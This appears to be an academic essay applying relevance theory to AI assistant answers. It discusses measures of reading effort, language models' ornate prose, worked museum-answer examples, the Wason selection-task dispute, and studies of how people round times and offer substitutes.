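The simplest proxy for processing effort is reading time. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated the normal speed of silent reading at 238 words per minute for English non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which has shorter words. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute. Children, old people and those reading English as a second language are slower. Brysbaert also shows that the normal speed often given in textbooks, 300 words per minute, is too high. Some of the early studies behind that figure used very easy texts.

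At the average reading speed, a 400-word answer takes about 1 minute 40 seconds to read, and the seventeen words about the ticket take four seconds. Most adults would need between 1 minute 20 seconds and 2 minutes 17 seconds for the longer answer.

Reading time calculated from a word count is only length in different units. The Birmingham reply gets three seconds, the same as any other twelve words. Timing real readers is better, because it would include the pause while someone tries to place Birmingham. But duration alone is a poor guide to effort, since, as Sperber and Wilson point out, a minute of intense concentration takes more effort than a minute of daydreaming. Timing also can't separate the effort of reaching a conclusion from the effort they exclude, such as registering what follows from it.

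People don't always read every word. The reading researcher Carver proposed that readers have five distinct speeds, from 138 words per minute for memorising to 650 for scanning. Brysbaert finds no evidence for distinct speeds, except for the difference between reading a text and scanning it. That difference matters for assistants because someone who scans a long answer for a single date spends less time on it than someone who reads it all.

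#### Surprisal

Another proxy for processing effort is surprisal, the information a word carries. It equals −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability given the words before it. According to surprisal theory, less predictable words take more effort to process. Researchers usually get the probabilities from a language model.

*Information Value* (Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández, 2023) compared surprisal with two sets of reading times, adjusted for sentence length. In eye-tracking data from 84 people, the best summary of surprisal had a correlation of 0.50 with reading time. In data from 35 people who revealed the text at their own pace, the best correlation was 0.22. Surprisal is therefore related to effort, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

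Surprisal overstates how surprising a paraphrase is. If a speaker could put the same thought in ten ways, the probability is split among them, so each looks unlikely even if the thought was expected. Surprisal also mixes up different kinds of unexpectedness, such as a rare word, an odd construction and a startling claim. Giulianelli and colleagues tried to separate these kinds by having language models generate plausible alternatives to each sentence, then measuring how far the actual sentence differed from the alternatives in wording, grammar or meaning. Differences in wording and grammar best predicted reading times, while differences in meaning best predicted how plausible people found a line of dialogue. Reading times may therefore reflect parsing more than the inferences relevance theory is about. More advanced models may not help, since Giulianelli and colleagues cite findings that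 surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well.

Minimising surprisal is also a problem in principle, because a surprising word may be the one the reader needs. If a commuter expects platform two and reads that the train leaves from platform nine, "nine" is the least predictable word in the answer and also the most useful. Rewriting the answer to minimise surprisal would remove the information the commuter needs.

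#### Readability scores

Readability formulas are cruder and need no language model. The best known is Rudolf Flesch's reading ease score, which uses only the average length of sentences and words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. The formula measures only sentence length and word length, and Brysbaert's comparison of fiction with non-fiction confirms that longer words slow readers down. The Birmingham reply has twelve words and eighteen syllables in one sentence, so it scores about 68, in the range usually described as plain English. It would get the same score with its words in random order, because the formula ignores word order.

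#### Eye tracking

Eye trackers can show which parts of a text take effort to read. A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps, stopping for about a quarter of a second at a time, and sometimes they jump back. Brysbaert recounts that in 1922 the psychologist Buswell considered words per minute too crude a measure and reported the number and length of stops on each line, along with the backward jumps. Carl describes a database of more than 5,000 sessions in which translation researchers have combined eye tracking with keystroke records.

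The recordings don't show why a reader paused. Someone who stops at "Birmingham" may be recalling a map, doubting the speaker or thinking about something unrelated. A short recording is ambiguous too, since, as Carl notes, readers also stop when a worthwhile interpretation seems out of reach. It could come from someone who understood the answer immediately or someone who gave up on it.

#### Self-reported load

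Researchers can also ask people how hard they had to think, for instance on a nine-point scale. The rating covers the whole task, including retrieval and doubt, and needs no equipment. But Van der Henst and Sperber point out that effort in their sense includes unconscious effort, which people can hardly report. If Sperber and Wilson are right that judgments of effort are comparative, asking readers which of two answers took more effort should work better than asking for a number.

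None of these proxies shows whether the reader understood. A more useful measure would be the time from when someone receives an answer until they can correctly say what they wanted to know, including any follow-up questions and checks. It would show that the ticket answer takes the reader a lot of effort, which word counts do not show.

### Ornate prose with little to say

Language models often write elaborately about very little. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Asim Bakhshi uses relevance theory to explain what is wrong with this. The sentence about algorithms and equity takes extra effort to read but doesn't produce the extra effects that would justify it. Its reader has to work through three parallel pairs of areas and then a description of the questions as "profound, multi-dimensional, and deeply interconnected".

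Bakhshi measures the gap by counting features of a text. The score, called form-meaning divergence, is

δ = ρ × ε_p / (ε_g + 1)

Here ρ is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, from a list of ten that includes rhetorical questions and the tricolon, a run of three parallel phrases. ε_p is the number of "performed" expressions of doubt per sentence, which sound humble without specifying what is uncertain or why, such as "admits no easy answers". ε_g is the number of genuine markers per sentence, which tie a claim to evidence or state how likely it is, as in "judging by the biopsy results". For example, an essay of 100 sentences with 20 devices, 11 performed doubts and 24 genuine markers scores 0.2 × 0.11 / 1.24, or about 0.018.

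Bakhshi applied the measure to 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and language models. The human texts date from before November 2022, so AI tools are unlikely to have contributed to them. The models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) wrote essays of about 1,500 words on the experts' topics.

| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Language models |
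|---|---|---|---|
| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Tricolons per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Performed doubts per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |

The models' score was nearly twice the experts', and the four models did not differ significantly from each other. The models' rhetorical devices were also spread more evenly through the text, whereas human writers tended to cluster theirs. Bakhshi takes this as a sign that the models use rhetoric by default, whether or not the argument needs it.

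The averages suggest that the difference in the score comes almost entirely from performed doubts, which are twice as common in the models' essays. Genuine markers hardly affect it, because adding 1 to them gives similar denominators, 1.28 for experts and 1.24 for models. The models' lack of rhetorical questions partly offsets their extra tricolons. The instructions may also have contributed. Bakhshi asked the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, an instruction the human writers didn't get. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced the models' empty hedging, but it could just as well have increased it.

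The formula also misses some of the prose it was meant to catch. One of Bakhshi's own examples of an overblown claim begins "Without question" and then states that sleep deprivation impairs, corrupts and destroys various mental functions. It contains no performed doubt, so a text made up of such sentences would score zero, as would plain padding.

More importantly for relevance theory, the study did not involve any readers, so it measured neither their effort nor what they learned. Tricolons may even be easy to read, since the first phrase lets the reader predict the shape of the other two. A language model did the annotation, and Bakhshi did not systematically check it against human coders. The study is good evidence that models have a recognisable style of empty elaboration. To find out how this style affects readers, researchers would have to time people reading ornate and plain versions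 of the same answer and test what they learned from each.

### Difficulty that helps and difficulty that impresses

Research on learning suggests that effort doesn't always make an answer worse. Students who close the book and try to recall a chapter find this harder than rereading it, but they usually remember more a week later. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls such obstacles "desirable difficulties".

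AI assistants can remove effort that helps people learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot, which required the least effort, did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody had AI. Other students had a version that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solution. They did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

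Van der Henst and Sperber say that the positive effects in relevance theory arguably include reorganising what you know so that it is more useful later. A student who works through a problem would then gain an effect that the copied solution doesn't provide. Some evidence suggests that people accept extra work for this kind of benefit without being told to. Wilson describes an experiment in which participants read that A is taller than B and C is taller than B, and had to say what follows. Those who drew a conclusion tended to answer that B is shorter than A and C, although it would have been easier to reuse the original wording and say that A and C are taller than B. The researchers' explanation is that a conclusion about one individual is more likely to combine with other things a person knows.

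This reply is reasonable, but it could make the theory too easy to defend, because its defenders can credit any effort that seems valuable with some hidden reorganisation. To avoid that, researchers have to measure the later benefit separately, as Bastani and colleagues did with their exam. The reply also doesn't excuse difficult writing in general, since untangling a badly written explanation of a method, unlike recalling the method, usually isn't part of learning it. Relevance also depends on when it is judged. The exam may be weeks away when a student asks for help, and a copied solution is worth something if the homework is due tonight.

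Difficulty can also mislead people about how much they have gained from a text. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber observes that readers normally consider obscurity a flaw, but often judge the obscure writings of intellectual gurus to be profound because they have failed to grasp them. He explains this partly by trust and authority. The presumption of relevance suggests how this could work. A reader who trusts the author expects the effort to be worthwhile and, if no good interpretation turns up, can conclude that the text is too deep rather than empty. Sperber argues that when many readers do this, a guru's reputation can keep growing well beyond what the work deserves.

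A questionnaire might count a reader's false belief that a text is profound as a positive effect, though it isn't one. People who rate a dense answer straight after reading it may credit it with conclusions they never reached, particularly if they trust its source. Asking them to explain the answer in their own words would be a simple way to check.

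## Weighing effects against effort

Whether a detailed answer is better than a short one depends on how much more the reader gains from it, how much harder the reader has to work for it, and how much gain justifies how much extra work. A researcher who could measure the first two exactly would still not know the third. Sperber and Wilson ask "which effects are worth which effort?" and conclude that the question probably has no general answer.

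### Why relevance is comparative

Sperber and Wilson compare relevance to flexibility. An object is more flexible the more easily it bends and the further it bends. If two rods bend equally far, the one that bends more easily is more flexible. But if one rod bends easily but not far, and another takes real force but bends double, the ordinary meaning of "flexible" doesn't determine which is more so. Sperber and Wilson define relevance on the same pattern, so that it increases with effects and decreases with effort.

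They accept that someone could define relevance as a quantity for a simple machine. Its designer could count implications and steps, then decide how many steps an implication is worth. For a business computer, the designer could value both in dollars.

Effects and effort are hard to measure in people, and people probably don't work out relevance as a number. If they did, they could compare any two inputs, however unrelated, and they don't seem able to. It is hard to say, for example, whether an advertisement for flower bulbs takes more effort to understand than a remark about swimming in chlorinated water. The weight people give to effort also varies. Someone alert will work for a conclusion that they would ignore when tired, and some people are generally more alert than others.

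Comparing inputs by both effect and effort gives a strict partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. Linglib, an online library of linguistic theories written as formal definitions, encodes relevance this way. If one input has more effect than another but also takes more effort, neither is more relevant. A detailed answer usually has more effect than a short one and takes more effort, so the definition of relevance alone does not rank them.

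### Three answers about a museum

Someone asks an assistant whether a museum opens on Monday. It doesn't, and the assistant could give any of three answers.

| Answer | Words | Effect | Seconds to read | Effect per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 20 |
| "No, the museum next opens on Tuesday at ten o'clock." | 10 | 8 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| The same facts with the week's hours, ticket prices and some history | 150 | 9 | 37.5 | 0.24 |

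The effect values are arbitrary. The reading times are based on four words a second, about average for adults. Each longer answer has more effect but takes more effort, so choosing one requires a rule that combines effect and effort.

One such rule is to divide effect by effort. "No" then scores much higher, and the ten-word answer would need an effect of 50 to match it. This seems wrong, since most people planning a visit would gladly spend two more seconds to find out when they can go. The ratio also depends on where we start counting effort. The reader has already typed the question and waited for a reply. If we add that time to the effort of each answer, the ten-word answer scores higher once the added time exceeds 3.5 seconds.

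Another rule is to subtract a cost for each second of reading:

net value = effect − c × seconds

Here c is the amount of effect needed to justify one more second. Going from one word to ten adds 3 units of effect and 2.25 seconds, so it is worthwhile if c is below 3/2.25, or about 1.33. Going from ten words to 150 adds 1 unit and 35 seconds, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 1/35, or about 0.029. The table gives the net values for three choices of c.

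| Cost per second | "No." | 10 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.50 | 3.00 | −66.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.98 | 7.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 7.98 | 8.63 |

The ten-word answer is best for any weight on effort between 0.029 and 1.33. The upper limit is nearly 47 times the lower one, so a rough estimate of the weight would be enough here.

However, the limits also depend on the effect values, which comparative judgments don't supply. People may be able to tell that the 150-word answer has more effect than the ten-word one without being able to say how much more. Their ranking would fit the values 5, 6 and 30 as well as it fits 5, 8 and 9. With 5, 6 and 30, the 150-word answer would be best with effort weighted at 0.1.

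A threshold rule selects the shortest answer that has enough effect, so it requires no exchange rate between effect and effort. If 5 units of effect are enough, the rule selects "No". If the reader needs 6, it selects the ten-word answer, and if the reader needs 9, the longest. Another rule is to limit effort and select the answer with the most effect within that limit.

Carl combines both kinds of limit in a diagram with effort on one axis and effect on the other. Worthwhile effects for acceptable effort are in one corner, and poor effects for excessive effort are in the opposite one. Curves show how effects build up as a translator works on a text. Some rise quickly, while others have not reached a worthwhile effect when the translator gives up.

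The museum answers would form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, since the first ten words add 8 units of effect and the next 140 add only 1. Carl cites two translation scholars, Gile and Lei, who expect a similar pattern in translation, where extra effort eventually adds little or even does harm. This pattern explains why there should be a good place to stop, but not where it is. Carl describes the boundary between the two corners as hypothetical, and the choice of answer depends on where that boundary lies. A limit of 30 seconds rules out the longest answer and a minimum effect of 6 rules out "No", but with looser limits all three are acceptable.

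### What optimal relevance adds

Clause (a) of the definition of optimal relevance might seem to fill this gap, because it sets a threshold by requiring an utterance to be relevant enough to be worth processing. Wilson and Sperber give some idea of how high this threshold is when they argue that an input is worth processing only if it is more relevant than anything else available at the time.

This suggests that the exchange rate between effects and effort depends on what the reader could have gained by spending the same time on something else. A visitor running to catch a bus gives up more with each second of reading than someone planning a holiday from the sofa, so they may need different answers to the same question. This seems the most promising way to interpret the exchange rate, but calculating it would still require measuring the value of the alternative in the same units as the answer's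 effects.

Clause (b) requires that nothing else the communicator was willing and able to produce would have been more relevant. All three museum answers satisfy it because none is more relevant than another. The clause excludes only answers that are worse in either effects or effort and no better in the other, such as "No" followed by a sentence that repeats it.

Sperber and Wilson's example of Mary telling Peter when she will be out appears to make more progress, since they conclude that she should add "at the Joneses'" if he cares where she is going. If he doesn't care, the addition takes effort and has no effect, so the message is more relevant without it. If he does care, the longer message has more effect but takes more effort, so it is more relevant only if the extra effect is large enough. It is easy to accept that the effect is large enough when the addition is three words long,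 but this is much less obvious for the 140 words about the museum.

### Effort as a tie-breaker

Researchers who have tried to make relevance theory more precise differ in how they weigh effects against effort. In *Conversational Implicatures*, Christoph Unger and Hendrik Buschmeier mostly do without an exchange rate between the two. In their example, Peter offers Mary coffee at six in the evening, and she replies that she doesn't want energizing drinks at that time of day. They compare five interpretations of her reply, which differ in the background knowledge Peter uses or in what he wants to know. They score each interpretation by adding up the KL divergences between Peter's beliefs before and after the reply, mainly his beliefs about which of eight drinks Mary would refuse.

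They choose between the interpretations in three steps:

1. Discard any interpretation that does not meet Peter's expectations, such as one that covers only coffee when he also wants to know what else to offer.
2. If two interpretations have the same score, keep the one that uses fewer stored facts, since it should take less effort.
3. Choose the remaining interpretation with the highest score.

The interpretation Mary intended scores 2.35. Adding facts about whether she is health-conscious leaves the score unchanged if Peter isn't interested in that, so the simpler interpretation is preferred. If he is interested, perhaps because he is also planning the food, the score rises to 2.42 and the richer interpretation is preferred.

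Effort therefore matters only in a tie. If we use the museum's effect values as scores, the same steps lead to the 150-word answer, and would do so even if its effect were only 8.01. This gives the reader's time almost no weight. However, Unger and Buschmeier designed the model to explain how a hearer interprets an utterance, and leave the speaker's choice of utterance to future work.

They also believe that one of their results shows effort lowering relevance even when interpretations differ in their effects. An interpretation that also sorts the drinks into hot and cold, which Peter doesn't need, scores only 0.74. But about nine-tenths of the drop comes from fruit tea. The probability that Mary would refuse fruit tea falls from 60% to 2% under the intended interpretation, but rises to 69% with the extra sorting. Peter reached a different conclusion because of the additional facts, so the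 lower score is little evidence about the role of effort.

### A common unit

Nobody would need an exchange rate if effects and effort came in the same unit. Dessalles (2011), in *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance*, points out that Sperber and Wilson give no details of how the mind computes relevance, and proposes a formula that measures everything in bits. An event is relevant if it is simpler to describe than to produce:

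U = C_w − C

Dessalles defines the unexpectedness of an event, U, as C_w − C. C_w is the generation complexity, the number of bits needed to specify how the world could have produced the event. C is the description complexity, the number of bits the observer needs to single the event out.

An event's unexpectedness is the number of bits needed to generate it minus the number needed to describe it. If a lottery draws the numbers 1 to 6 out of 49, generating that result takes about 34 bits, the same as any other draw, but describing it takes far fewer, which is why people would talk about it. Suppose instead that a 40-year-old stranger died last week in a distant place. Generating that event takes about 11 bits, enough to pick one week out of her life, but singling her out from seven billion people takes 33. Unexpectedness is −22 bits, so the event is not worth reporting. If she had been a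 neighbour, a much shorter description would have been enough, and unexpectedness could have been positive.

The formula works well for anecdotes. Dessalles analyses a conversation in which a student tells a friend about running into a nude model from a drawing class, now fully dressed, in a Chicago restaurant "just last week". Recent events are easier to single out, so dating the encounter to last week takes nearly six fewer bits than dating it to a year ago, which makes the coincidence more unexpected and the story better.

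Unexpectedness is a less suitable measure for the museum example. If someone thinks the museum is equally likely to be open or closed on Monday, the answer "closed" takes one bit to generate and one bit to describe, so its unexpectedness is zero, even though it is exactly what they wanted to know. Dessalles defines relevance separately for replies, which are relevant if they make an earlier topic less unexpected. That definition would cover an explanation for a visitor puzzled to find the doors locked on a Wednesday, but not an answer to a plain question about opening days.

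Description complexity also differs from reading effort, because the fact that the museum is closed is equally easy to single out whether an assistant states it in one word or 150. Dessalles also acknowledges that emotion matters, since losing lives affects people more than losing ten euros. Relevance then depends on both emotion and unexpectedness, and Dessalles leaves open how to combine them, so this account also faces the problem of weighing two factors.

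Carl also proposes a common unit, based on a theory from neuroscience that living things survive by keeping their expectations in line with their surroundings. The theory describes the mismatch with a quantity called free energy, which one can write as:

free energy = complexity − accuracy

Complexity is how far someone has to change their beliefs to account for what they observe, measured as a KL divergence. Accuracy is how well the new beliefs predict the observation. Carl argues that relevance is inversely proportional to free energy and treats the change in beliefs as effort.

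When KL divergence measures effort, as in Carl's approach, the main benefit of an answer to a reader is counted as effort. A visitor who is surprised to learn that the museum is closed has to change their beliefs a lot, so the news would count as effortful because they learned something from it. Unger and Buschmeier instead use KL divergence to measure effect. Carl's approach may suit translators better, because the effects in translation are changes that the translator makes to a text.

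### A cost parameter

Rational speech act models come closest to the subtraction rule. In these probabilistic models, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, a speaker chooses words by reasoning about how a listener will interpret them. A common version defines the utility of an utterance u for conveying a state of affairs s as:

U(u, s) = ln P(s|u) − cost(u)

A listener who takes the words literally would assign probability P(s|u) to s after hearing u. The speaker usually chooses the utterance with the highest utility but sometimes picks another. The speaker chooses u with probability proportional to exp(αU), where U is the utility of u and a higher α makes the speaker choose the highest-utility utterance more often.

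Suppose we replace the information term, ln P(s|u), with the effect values from the museum example, subtract 0.1 per second and set α to 1. The model then gives the ten-word answer 87% of the time, the 150-word answer 7% and "No" 5%.

With the original information term, the result depends on what s includes. If s is only whether the museum opens on Monday, all three answers convey it completely, and "No" is best under any positive penalty for effort. Suppose s also includes the next opening time, and "No" leaves the listener with eight equally likely possibilities. "No" then loses ln 8, or about 2.08, and the ten-word answer is better if the penalty per second is less than about 0.92. The 150-word answer can be best only if s includes something that the other two don't convey. A modeller therefore has to decide what the listener wants to know before using the penalty to compare answers.

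The cost term is a free parameter, which modellers set by hand or fit to data. It often represents the speaker's effort in producing an utterance, whereas the concern with an assistant's long answer is the reader's effort. Still, modellers can fit the parameter to people's choices to estimate how much effect offsets a given amount of effort. If the effect values are right, a visitor who prefers the ten-word answer to both of the others is acting as if each second of effort offsets between 0.029 and 1.33 units of effect.

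### The dispute over the selection task

Relevance theory may predict too little because it doesn't specify how much effect justifies a given amount of effort. If people make an extra effort, a relevance theorist can conclude that the effects were worth it, and if they don't, that the effects were too small. Oaksford and Chater (1995) raise a similar objection in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, their contribution to a dispute about a famous reasoning puzzle.

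The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the puzzle, known as the selection task, in 1966. In one version, participants see four cards showing A, G, 7 and 8. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they need to turn over to judge whether this rule is true: if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other. The correct choice is A and 8, because the rule would be broken by an A without a 7 on its back or an 8 with an A on its back. The 7 can't break the rule, whatever is on the other side. Only about 10% of people get this right. Most choose A and 7, or just A.

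In *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) argue that most people treat the task's rule like any other remark they have to understand. They draw conclusions from it in the order they come to mind, and stop when the rule seems relevant enough. They then choose the cards that would test those conclusions.

| Conclusion drawn from the rule | Cards chosen |
|---|---|
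| Any card with an A has a 7 | A |
| There are cards with an A and a 7 | A and 7 |
| There are no cards with an A and without a 7 | A and 8 |

The conclusion that leads to the correct choice usually takes more effort to reach and has no further effects, so most people stop before reaching it. Stopping early is reasonable. Sperber and colleagues calculate that if the A and 8 cards are equally likely to break the rule, someone who checks only the A will judge the rule correctly at least three times in four. They predicted that making the missing conclusion easier to reach or more rewarding would get most people to choose correctly, whatever the rule was about.

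One experiment varied effect and effort separately. Participants read about a machine that prints cards, and the rule was that any card with a 6 on its front has an E on its back. In the high-effect versions, the machine had been making mistakes and a Mr Bianchi had repaired it, so it was worth knowing that there would be no more 6s without an E. In the low-effect versions, the machine was supposed to print at random, and Mr Bianchi thought it had started to follow the rule. The low-effort versions used only the numbers 4 and 6 and the letters E and A, while the high-effort versions allowed any number and letter.

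Each version had 22 participants. The table shows how many of them chose the card without an E, which people usually miss.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| High effect | 15 | 10 |
| Low effect | 11 | 4 |

The four versions give six comparisons, and relevance theory correctly predicts five of them. It makes no prediction about whether people do better with high effect and high effort or with low effect and low effort. Both factors differ between those two versions, as they do between the museum answers, and the counts were almost the same, at 10 and 11.

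Oaksford and Chater explain the same choices with a quantitative measure, expected information gain, which they present as a precise version of relevance. It is the average amount by which turning over a card would reduce uncertainty about whether the rule holds or the two sides of the cards are unrelated. They suggest that people choose the cards with the highest expected information gain.

The measure depends on how common the features in the rule are. To test whether all ravens are black, for instance, it makes sense to look at ravens rather than at things that aren't black, because there are countless such things and hardly any are ravens. When both features are rare, the usual choice of A and 7 is more informative than the supposedly correct one. When either feature is common, the 8 is more informative than the 7.

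This explains some of the other results too. With the rule "if a volunteer is male, then he is married", 13 of 17 participants chose the card for an unmarried person. When the rule concerned dark hair instead of marriage, only 7 of 19 chose the corresponding card. Sperber and colleagues attribute this to the word "bachelors", which they say makes unmarried men easy to think of. Oaksford and Chater call this a reasonable speculation, but object that it doesn't follow from any well-specified theory of relevance. They point out that most people are married, so being married is not rare. For the printing machine, their measure correlated at 0.89 with the number of people who chose each card.

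Oaksford and Chater's numbers rest on their own judgments. The participants were Italian, so Oaksford and Chater had to explain why dark hair would count as rare. They argued that when a character in the story says men with dark hair love children, the remark would be uninformative if most men had dark hair. This is itself an argument about how people interpret remarks. For the printing machine, they assumed that participants saw only a 10% chance that the rule did not hold. They also changed one of the probabilities implied by the story, because their model could not accommodate it.

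Oaksford and Chater's measure, which has no term for effort, exposes a weakness in the experiment. In the low-effort versions, a 6 is one of two possible numbers, while in the high-effort versions they count it as one of nine. The change that makes the task harder also makes the features in the rule rarer, so the experiment can't show that effort was responsible for the results. Relevance theory doesn't predict how the version with low effect and low effort will compare with the one with high effect and high effort, but their model does. It gives the card without an E a score of 1.09 in the first and 0.57 in the second. The counts of 11 and 10 don't show such a large difference.

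### What comparisons can settle

Wilson and Sperber reply that experiments don't require an absolute measure of effort or effect. People can often tell which of two inputs is more relevant, and researchers can change one factor while keeping the other the same. The results can then contradict the theory. For example, it would have counted against the theory if fewer people had chosen the card without an E when exceptions to the rule were easier to think of.

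Testing the same people under different conditions makes such comparisons more reliable, because people differ in how much effort they are willing to make. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos*, used this design for the selection task and found that the same rule could lead to the usual mistake or the correct choice, depending on the context. Psychologists still disagreed about the cause. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby attributed some correct choices to a specialised ability to reason about social contracts. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task*, replied that people's understanding of the rule tends to determine their choices before any such ability comes into play.

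The reply is convincing for experiments in which researchers manage to change only effort. It is less helpful for choosing an assistant's answers, because extra information almost always takes extra words. Each pair of museum answers differs in both effect and effort, so comparing one factor at a time cannot rank them.

Comparing answers can still help improve the options an assistant chooses from. Suppose an editor cuts the 150-word answer to 60 words without losing anything the visitor wants. Its effect is still 9, but it now takes 15 seconds to read, so it is more relevant than the original however reading time is weighed against effect. Its extra unit of effect over the ten-word answer now takes 12.5 more seconds of reading instead of 35. The longer answer is therefore the better choice whenever a second of reading offsets less than 0.08 units of effect, up from 0.029 before the cut.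 A visitor in a hurry may still be better off with the ten-word answer.

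## How people fit answers to the questioner's needs

People constantly weigh effects against effort when they answer questions, without using a formula, and researchers can study how they do this by asking them questions. In the simplest case, a stranger asks for the time, and someone whose watch reads 3:08 will often say it is 3:10. That is strictly false, but a stranger with an appointment at 3:30 can still correctly conclude that there is no need to hurry.

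### Rounding the time

Under relevance theory, a rounded answer is usually better than an exact one, as Mary's easier figure of 120 miles was for Peter. If speakers cared most about saying what is true, rounding would be a forgivable lapse. In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002) tested relevance theory's claim by asking strangers in France for the time.

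The experimenters did not look at people's watches, so they had to estimate how many had rounded. One minute in five is a multiple of five, so 20% of answers would be multiples of five even if everyone were exact. The share of people who round is therefore:

(share of answers in multiples of five − 20%) / 80%

If 65.8% of answers are multiples of five, for example, about 57% of people are rounding.

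| Experiment | Situation | Answers | People who rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analogue watch | 49 | 97% |
| 1 | Digital watch | 38 | 57% |
| 2 | Plain request | 44 | 94% |
| 2 | Asker is setting a watch | 42 | 49% |
| 3 | 16 to 30 minutes before the asker's appointment | 40 | 97% |
| 3 | 0 to 14 minutes before the appointment | 59 | 75% |

The first experiment tested a rival explanation, that people round to save effort. Most analogue watches mark only every fifth minute, so the nearest mark is the easiest thing to read. A digital watch shows the exact time, and rounding it takes an extra step. The experimenters approached male science students at a Paris university because digital watches were unusually popular among them. More than half of those with digital watches still rounded, so saving effort can't be the whole explanation. It is probably a large part of it, though, since the rate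 was 40 percentage points higher among people with analogue watches.

People might also round out of caution, if they aren't sure their watch is right to the minute. In the second experiment, the asker held up a watch and said it was going wrong, which made an exact answer more useful. Everyone approached had an analogue watch, so being exact took more effort, but about half now gave the time to the minute. Van der Henst and Sperber point out that the other half's answers may also have been optimally relevant, because the definition allows for speakers who are unable or unwilling to do better. So no single rounded answer could count against the theory. The evidence comes from the difference between the two groups, which caution and laziness alone would not produce.

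In the third, subtler experiment, every asker said they had an appointment at a certain time, such as 3:30. The two experimenters did not know what the study was about. At 3:08 an error of two minutes hardly matters, but at 3:28 it could determine whether the asker relaxes or starts to worry. Fewer people rounded when the appointment was close, although nobody had told them that precision mattered. A quarter of those asked close to the appointment gave an exact time, about half the proportion who did so when the asker was visibly setting a watch.

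The second and third experiments are good evidence that people adjust an answer to what the asker can do with it, which in relevance theory means attending to effects. The evidence that speakers also try to spare the listener effort comes mostly from rounded answers by people wearing digital watches, and habit could plausibly explain those answers too. People who learned to tell the time from a clock face may say "half past four" at 4:28 because that is how they talk about time. Van der Henst and colleagues did not measure whether their askers found round times easier to process.

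In *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions* (2008), Gibbs and Bryant report four more experiments on real answers to "Do you have the time?" Besides the times people gave, they studied the other words people used, their hesitations, and how long they took to answer. Gibbs and Bryant argue that words like "almost", fillers like "uh" and "um", and pauses help the listener, for instance by making it easier to infer that a rounded time is good enough. "It is almost 3" conveys both that the number is round and that the true time is a little earlier. An "um" is more ambiguous, because the speaker may just be reading a dial, but the listener can learn from it either way. A written answer has no audible pauses, so the writer has to use a word such as "roughly" instead.

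People also adjust their answers to who is asking. In *Modeling (im)precision in context* (2022), Mühlenbernd and Solt asked participants to imagine that they had seen a car accident and were telling either a police officer or a neighbour at a party what time it happened. Participants gave the officer more precise times. Mühlenbernd and Solt reproduced the answers with a probabilistic model in which the speaker trades off informativity, accuracy and simplicity for the hearer.

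### Saying more than the question asks

Rounding leaves out detail that the asker doesn't need, but people also add information that nobody asked for. Suppose a bar serves only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks the bartender, "Do you have iced tea?" "No" answers the question completely, but most people would also mention the iced coffee, and few would mention the wine.

In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023), Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues gave 162 people short stories of this kind and asked them to type a reply. Each story listed three available options: a good substitute for the requested item (iced coffee), a similar but less suitable item (soda) and an unrelated one (Chardonnay). The stories came in pairs, and the good substitute in one was the unrelated option in the other, so people couldn't do well just by naming the more familiar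 item.

Replies that offered only the good substitute were the most common. For every 100 of these, the researchers' regression implies about 35 replies that mentioned the similar item, with or without the substitute, 19 that listed everything, and fewer than one that offered only something unrelated. Bare refusals were also much less common than offers of the substitute.

Iced coffee resembles iced tea, so people might have just named the most similar item. A second experiment, with 130 people, separated similarity from usefulness. In one story, someone asks, "Do you have a blanket?" You have a pillow, a sleeping bag, some bubble wrap and a carpet to spare. The blanket is for a sleepover in one version and for protecting a large mirror during a move in the other. The pillow is the most similar to a blanket in general, but the sleeping bag is the best substitute for the sleepover and the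 bubble wrap is the best for the mirror.

People's suggestions changed with the asker's purpose. A third of replies named only the best substitute, and another third named a different selection of the sensible options. Only 3% listed everything, and 8% offered nothing. This fits relevance theory well, because the same sentence about bubble wrap has a worthwhile effect on one asker and almost none on the other.

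### Inferring the goal from the question

The customer never says why they want iced tea, so the bartender has to guess. *Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIOR-PQ, a model of how the bartender could do this. (A polar question is a yes/no question.) PRIOR-PQ is a rational speech act model that builds on van Rooij's idea that a good answer helps the asker make a decision.

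1. Start with a simple respondent who gives no thought to the asker's goals and picks at random among acceptable true answers.
2. Imagine askers with different goals, who each choose the question that should help them most if such a respondent answers it. Someone who wants iced coffee does best to ask about iced coffee.
3. Reason backwards from the question to the goal with Bayes' rule: P(goal | question) is proportional to P(question | goal) × P(goal). A question about iced tea most likely comes from someone who wants iced tea.
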